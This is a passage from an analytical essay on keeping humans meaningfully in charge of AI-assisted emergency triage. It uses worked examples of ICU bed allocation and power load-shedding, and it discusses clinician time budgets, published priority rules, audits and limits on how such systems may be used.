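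Researchers have given lawmakers little help with this problem. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that they barely examined urgency or high stakes. It suggests that urgency might justify more flexible rules and high stakes stricter ones. Disaster triage is both urgent and high-stakes, so this does not settle how strict its rules should be. Lawmakers could be flexible about who approves each decision during the emergency and strict about how the system is tested beforehand. Article 14 leaves some room for this because it ties oversight to a system's risks and context of use. For example, a specialist can oversee software that assigns beds each morning in ways that are impossible when software acts within seconds.

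## What preserving human moral agency requires in practice

A hospital could obey every one of these laws and still have a specialist who signs whatever the software recommends. For her to make real decisions, the hospital must settle many questions before the crisis, protect her time during it, and afterwards review what she decided and why. Utilities must do the same, although in a sudden grid failure the crisis stage may last only seconds.

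### Before the crisis

Accountable people have to choose the priority rules, publish them, and listen to those the rules will affect. Dutch doctors' organisations did much of this during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Abma, Olthuis and colleagues explain in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (2023). The organisations took advice from ethicists and the national patient federation, and consulted groups of citizens about the non-medical criteria.

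The details of such a rule can determine who lives. Under the Dutch guidelines, a better chance of survival counts only if the difference is more than 20 per cent. Anna's chance is 60 per cent and Ben's is 50, so the difference is too small to count. If both would need the bed for about the same time and neither was a health worker infected on duty, Ben would get it because he belongs to a younger age group. A hospital that wanted only to save the most lives would choose Anna. Both rules are defensible, but neither a software company nor a tired specialist should choose between them.

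The people who will apply a rule also need to try it out. Abma and colleagues gave eight triage teams from four Dutch hospitals eight invented patients each. The teams ranked them similarly, but sometimes skipped criteria and often disagreed about whether two patients' chances differed by 20 per cent. To avoid drawing lots, two intensive-care specialists discussed counting a 10 per cent difference as 20 because one patient seemed keener to fight. One team put a young woman who had repeatedly attempted suicide in last place, although the guidelines gave her the first free bed. Everyone had received some training, yet many did not know the guidelines in detail.

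The software needs testing too, and hospitals may have to do it themselves, since emergency departments often use locally developed, unregulated risk scores, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). An average can hide worse results for some groups. In Disaster Recovery Journal's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements*, the paramedic Emily James imagines software that positions ambulances to shorten the average response time but leaves a poor district waiting longer. If a fifth of calls come from that district, and its waits grow by four minutes while everyone else's shrink by three and a half, the average still improves by two minutes. James wants agencies to check the training data before they start using a system, report results by area, income, race and language, and give the people affected a formal way to complain.

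Staff also have to practise without the AI. Many of the most robust systems depend on a network connection, as Kates and Martuscello point out in Domestic Preparedness, and a disaster may cut that connection. If the software is more accurate than the staff, practising without it on real patients would harm some of them, so hospitals should use invented patients or old records.

### During the crisis

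A named person has to be in charge. According to *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, triage officers in San Diego County needed training in allocating critical care, knowledge of conditions in both their hospital and the region, and experience with the kind of patient they were ranking.

The person making a decision needs five things for it to be a real one, including time, information and the authority to refuse. Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on oversight of medical AI, adds the practical ability to intervene. An operator may have the authority to overrule a switching program but be unable to do so because it opens the breakers before she finds the right screen.

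The specialist also needs to see how uncertain the software is. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, cites a study in which heart rate estimates from drone video were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall and failed completely in a third of recordings. A screen that shows only a category and a confidence score hides this. Longo wants designers to show when sensors disagree and to label guessed values as guesses. The hospital's log should then record what the specialist could see when she decided. Otherwise it will record only that she approved, and she will be blamed despite not having been shown the uncertainty.

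More information takes longer to read, though. For Anna and Ben, the most useful addition might be a single line warning that the ranking would reverse if the estimates were slightly wrong.

### The arithmetic of attention

If a real decision about one patient takes four minutes, one clinician can make 15 an hour. If 40 patients arrive in that hour, more staff, a preset rule or AI must deal with the other 25. Three clinicians could decide all 40 cases within the hour, but a hospital in crisis may not have three to spare.

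Four minutes may be optimistic. The Dutch teams, who knew they had plenty of time, took 56 minutes on average to rank their eight patients. That is seven minutes per patient, and even the fastest team took more than four and a half. One participant expected to finish such a list in five minutes in a real crisis, or under 40 seconds per patient.

People can sort casualties at about that speed. *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics* reports that trainees in a mass-casualty exercise took about 35 seconds to assess each dummy. In a Heidelberg exercise with 91 simulated casualties, described in *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, staff took 59 seconds on average to triage the most urgent. They put 75.4 per cent of all casualties in the right category, and rated about one in nine of the most urgent too low. But this sorting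 would establish only that Anna and Ben both need intensive care, without settling the choice between them. It also uses up attention. A clinician who sorted all 40 patients herself at 35 seconds each would have time left for only nine decisions.

If a clinician has an hour for 40 cases and needs four minutes to decide each one properly, she can decide 15. A hospital might instead ask her to review the software's recommendation for all 40, which leaves 90 seconds per case. That is enough time to read the recommendation and glance at the record, but not to make her own decision. Under that pressure she would probably agree with most of the recommendations, and the hospital's records would still show 40 human decisions. If she decides 15 cases properly, the hospital openly delegates the other 25, and the people who set the rule for delegating them are responsible for those decisions.

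Reviewing every case could still catch more mistakes than reviewing only the hardest ones. Suppose the software gets three of the 15 hardest cases wrong and one of the other 25, and a clinician who spends four minutes on each hard case catches two of the three mistakes. To do as well by reviewing all 40 cases for 90 seconds each, she would have to catch two of the four mistakes. She might manage that if the mistakes were obvious, such as an overlooked refusal of treatment, but a nurse could check for those. She is much less likely to notice a bad survival estimate in 90 seconds.

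### Choosing the 25

The clinician should decide the cases where the answer is unclear and a refusal could be fatal. Suppose 40 patients are being considered for ten free intensive-care beds. Of these, 22 are mildly ill and would almost certainly recover on an ordinary ward. Three would gain so much more from a bed than anyone else that no plausible error in the estimates would change the result. Software can apply the published rule to these 25. The other 15 are seriously ill and would gain similar amounts from the seven remaining beds. The clinician chooses among them, and so makes all eight refusals that could be fatal.

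A clinician should review some patients whatever the software estimates, including those with contradictory records, those who may have refused treatment, and those with a condition that was rare in the training data. Any nurse should also be able to add a patient to the clinician's list.

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division, in which AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and supports clinicians on the rest. The simulated pandemic gives this some support, because participants followed the guidelines best when they divided the patients with the AI. But Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that telling easy cases from difficult ones in advance may be harder than it seems. A hospital can test how well it sorts cases by having clinicians decide a random sample of the "easy" ones without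 seeing the AI's answer.

If 30 of the 40 patients were seriously ill, one clinician could not decide every refusal. The hospital would then have to find a second clinician or let the rule decide some of them, and it should acknowledge which it did.

### Afterwards

Dutch triage teams do not speak to patients or their families. This protects the teams, but it leaves Ben with a messenger who cannot answer for the decision. It would be better if a team member wrote down the reason at the time and met him or his family once the rush was over. If the rule alone settled his case, someone who helped set it should tell him so.

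People harmed by an ambulance system or a power cut may not know there was a decision to explain. James points out that lenders send a letter to people they turn down, but nobody tells a patient that software sent her nearest ambulance to wait in another district. Agencies therefore have to publish what their systems did, without waiting for complaints.

Reviewers should look at cases where staff agreed with the software as well as those where they overruled it. Following the philosopher Maureen Sie, Longo distinguishes between people who were overloaded or not competent, people who culpably broke a norm, and people who reasonably disagree with the norm itself. A clinician who keeps overruling the priority for essential workers because she thinks it unfair may have found a fault in the rule. One who never read the notes may need more time, more training or a reprimand. Staff will record their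 reasons honestly only if managers don't use these records to decide promotions.

### The bed

Suppose the hospital has chosen to save the most lives and has no minimum difference like the Dutch one. The work on Anna and Ben could then go like this:

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Runs the draft rule on invented patients and lists odd results | The hospital's board hears patients and staff, then chooses and publishes the rule |
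| On arrival | Estimates each patient's chances, shows the margin of error and missing data, and searches for a bed elsewhere | The specialist examines both patients and notes whom she would choose |
| Decision | Shows its recommendation and the reasons for it | The specialist compares it with her own view, chooses, and records why |
| Afterwards | Keeps updating Ben's estimate and watches for a free bed | The specialist tells Ben, and other clinicians later review the case |

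At four minutes each, two patients take eight minutes, and the staff can keep treating both meanwhile. The specialist will normally choose Anna. If she finds that Ben's lung disease is an old misdiagnosis and his real chance is 65 per cent, she should choose him. She should not choose him merely because he is younger, since the hospital has already settled that question publicly. If she finds the rule indefensible, she can refuse to apply it and hand the case to a colleague, but she has to say so.

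### The 400 MW

The operator has ten minutes, so more of the work has to happen beforehand. Months ago, the utility should have matched its register of medical equipment to its feeders, connected the register to the control room's software, and given batteries to people in Eastfield. Its managers should also have decided how much extra risk of a regional blackout an operator may take to spare them.

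Suppose 6,000 people in the region rely on oxygen machines, including 1,500 in Eastfield and 100 in the three alternative districts. Cutting power to Eastfield puts 1,500 of them at risk. Cutting power to the other districts, the slower plan, puts 100 at risk if it works and all 6,000 if it fails. By this count, the slower plan is better if its chance of failure is below about 24 per cent. But a regional blackout would last longer and also affect hospitals and water pumps, so the managers might set the limit at 5 per cent.

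If the slower plan takes seven minutes and cutting Eastfield takes one, the ten minutes could go as follows:

- *Up to minute 2.* The AI estimates that the slower plan has a 2 per cent chance of failing and shows how many people on oxygen each plan would affect. The operator checks that nothing important is missing and chooses the slower plan.
- *Minutes 2 to 9.* On the operator's order, the software opens breakers in the three districts and recalculates the load on the line after each one. Other staff start calling people on the register.
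- *Minute 9.* If the line is still overloaded, the software cuts Eastfield under a preset rule. A regional blackout would cut Eastfield's power anyway.

The same rule applies if the operator has not chosen a plan by then. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) includes a design that combines advance instructions with a person's control at the moment of decision. The Eastfield plan does much the same, although only the advance instructions would remain in a frequency collapse.

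### Fixed limits on use

A tool that people accept for one purpose can end up serving another. Longo warns that a system for triaging casualties could quietly become a system for surveillance or targeting, and supports "ethical hard stops" to prevent this.

ATRACT, a British research project, has tried to set such limits for a drone that helps medics prioritise battlefield casualties. In the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, Lee, Kenning and colleagues rule out any lethal mode. They also ask whether medics can use the drone to understand their surroundings without turning it into an intelligence source, which would breach the Geneva Conventions. Medics must be able to override or reject the drone's output, and to challenge a casualty's triage category by repeating the assessment. The checklist calls for a map of who is responsible at each stage and access for outside auditors. The Ministry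 of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that the team would complete the checklist at regular intervals.

The team has since built and tested a prototype, described in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026). They filmed cadets from a drone while the cadets wore chest sensors and acted out six scripts, such as limping, crawling, or walking and collapsing. Because the cadets were healthy, the researchers used intensive-care records to alter some of their heart and breathing rates to resemble those of injured people. The system identified the right action 85.7 per cent of the time, but nearly all the accuracy figures are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they tested it on very few clips. One version mistook an arm injury for a collapse. The researchers accept that the system is not yet fit for the battlefield, and they leave the final decision to a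 person. Rusiecki and colleagues, whose robot assessed casualties in DARPA's competition, left such safeguards to future development.

ATRACT's limits may not hold. A checklist binds only the team that fills it in, and somebody else could use similar software to tell running soldiers from wounded ones. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* that trustworthiness comes from governance, documentation and oversight rather than from code alone. That is true, but code can make a limit much harder to ignore. For example, a drone that sends a casualty's location only to the medic and then deletes it is safer than one whose owners have promised not to misuse the data.

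Hospitals also need limits, because a survival score designed for a pandemic would give them an excuse to turn away expensive patients in an ordinary week. San Diego's plan allowed crisis triage only after a health system had used up its ability to expand. A hospital could build a similar limit into its software, so that the software starts ranking patients only after two named officials declare a crisis and stops when the declaration expires.

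### What it costs to keep people in charge

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If all 40 patients were waiting at the start of the hour and one clinician decided every case, patients would wait an average of 78 minutes before she began their case. If she took only the 15 hardest cases, those patients would wait an average of 28 minutes. Some may deteriorate even in that time, so she should see the most unstable first.

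Ranking patients in teams also takes many staff. At the Dutch teams' pace, ranking 40 patients within an hour would take five teams of nearly four members each. The hospital would need about 19 people, most of them doctors whom the wards also need. Having one clinician work from a clear rule takes far fewer staff, but she has nobody to correct her, and the Dutch team members often corrected one another.

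The people who decide also suffer. Guidelines that gave no priority to pregnancy upset several of the Dutch participants, even though the patients were invented. One said, "There are young pregnant women dying because of us." Distance may not protect decision-makers much. Longo reports that operators of remote drones can feel close to the people they watch while being unable to help them. Hospitals can offer counselling and keep triage shifts short, but shorter shifts require more trained people.

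### Objections from both sides

People who think a human must decide can object that these arrangements let too much through. Abulibdeh (2026, *Who's really in the loop?*) calls human oversight of medical AI "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning its output. That description fits 40 reviews at 90 seconds each, and fits 15 decisions at four minutes each less well, but a hospital under pressure will be tempted to keep shortening the four minutes. So it should treat four minutes as a fixed minimum and, when too many patients arrive, openly pass more cases to the rule.

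Susienka could still object that nobody makes a judgement about the other 25 patients. For most of them this seems a small loss, because the software has not refused them anything they badly need. But if it misclassifies a seriously ill patient as a mild case, she would be refused a bed without anyone having considered her. Ward staff therefore have to keep reassessing patients and be able to send them back to the clinician.

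Those who want AI to decide will say that these arrangements lose too many lives. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the view of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation. Leaving the close cases to people risks the fewest lives, provided the software's estimates are roughly right. If a clinician wrongly reverses the software's ranking in three pairs of patients whose chances of survival differ by five percentage points, the expected loss is 0.15 of a life. A single mistake between patients whose chances differ by 50 points has an expected loss of 0.5 of a life.

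If the patients really were equal, a lottery would settle close cases just as well as clinicians and much faster, but it would not reveal that one of them had been misdiagnosed. A hospital can measure whether clinicians catch such errors often enough. If its records show that their overrides do more harm than good, as the Swedish dispatchers' overrides seem to have done, it could let them overrule the software only when they can name a fact it lacked or a reason the rule should not apply. This would harm some patients, because doctors are sometimes right before they can explain why.
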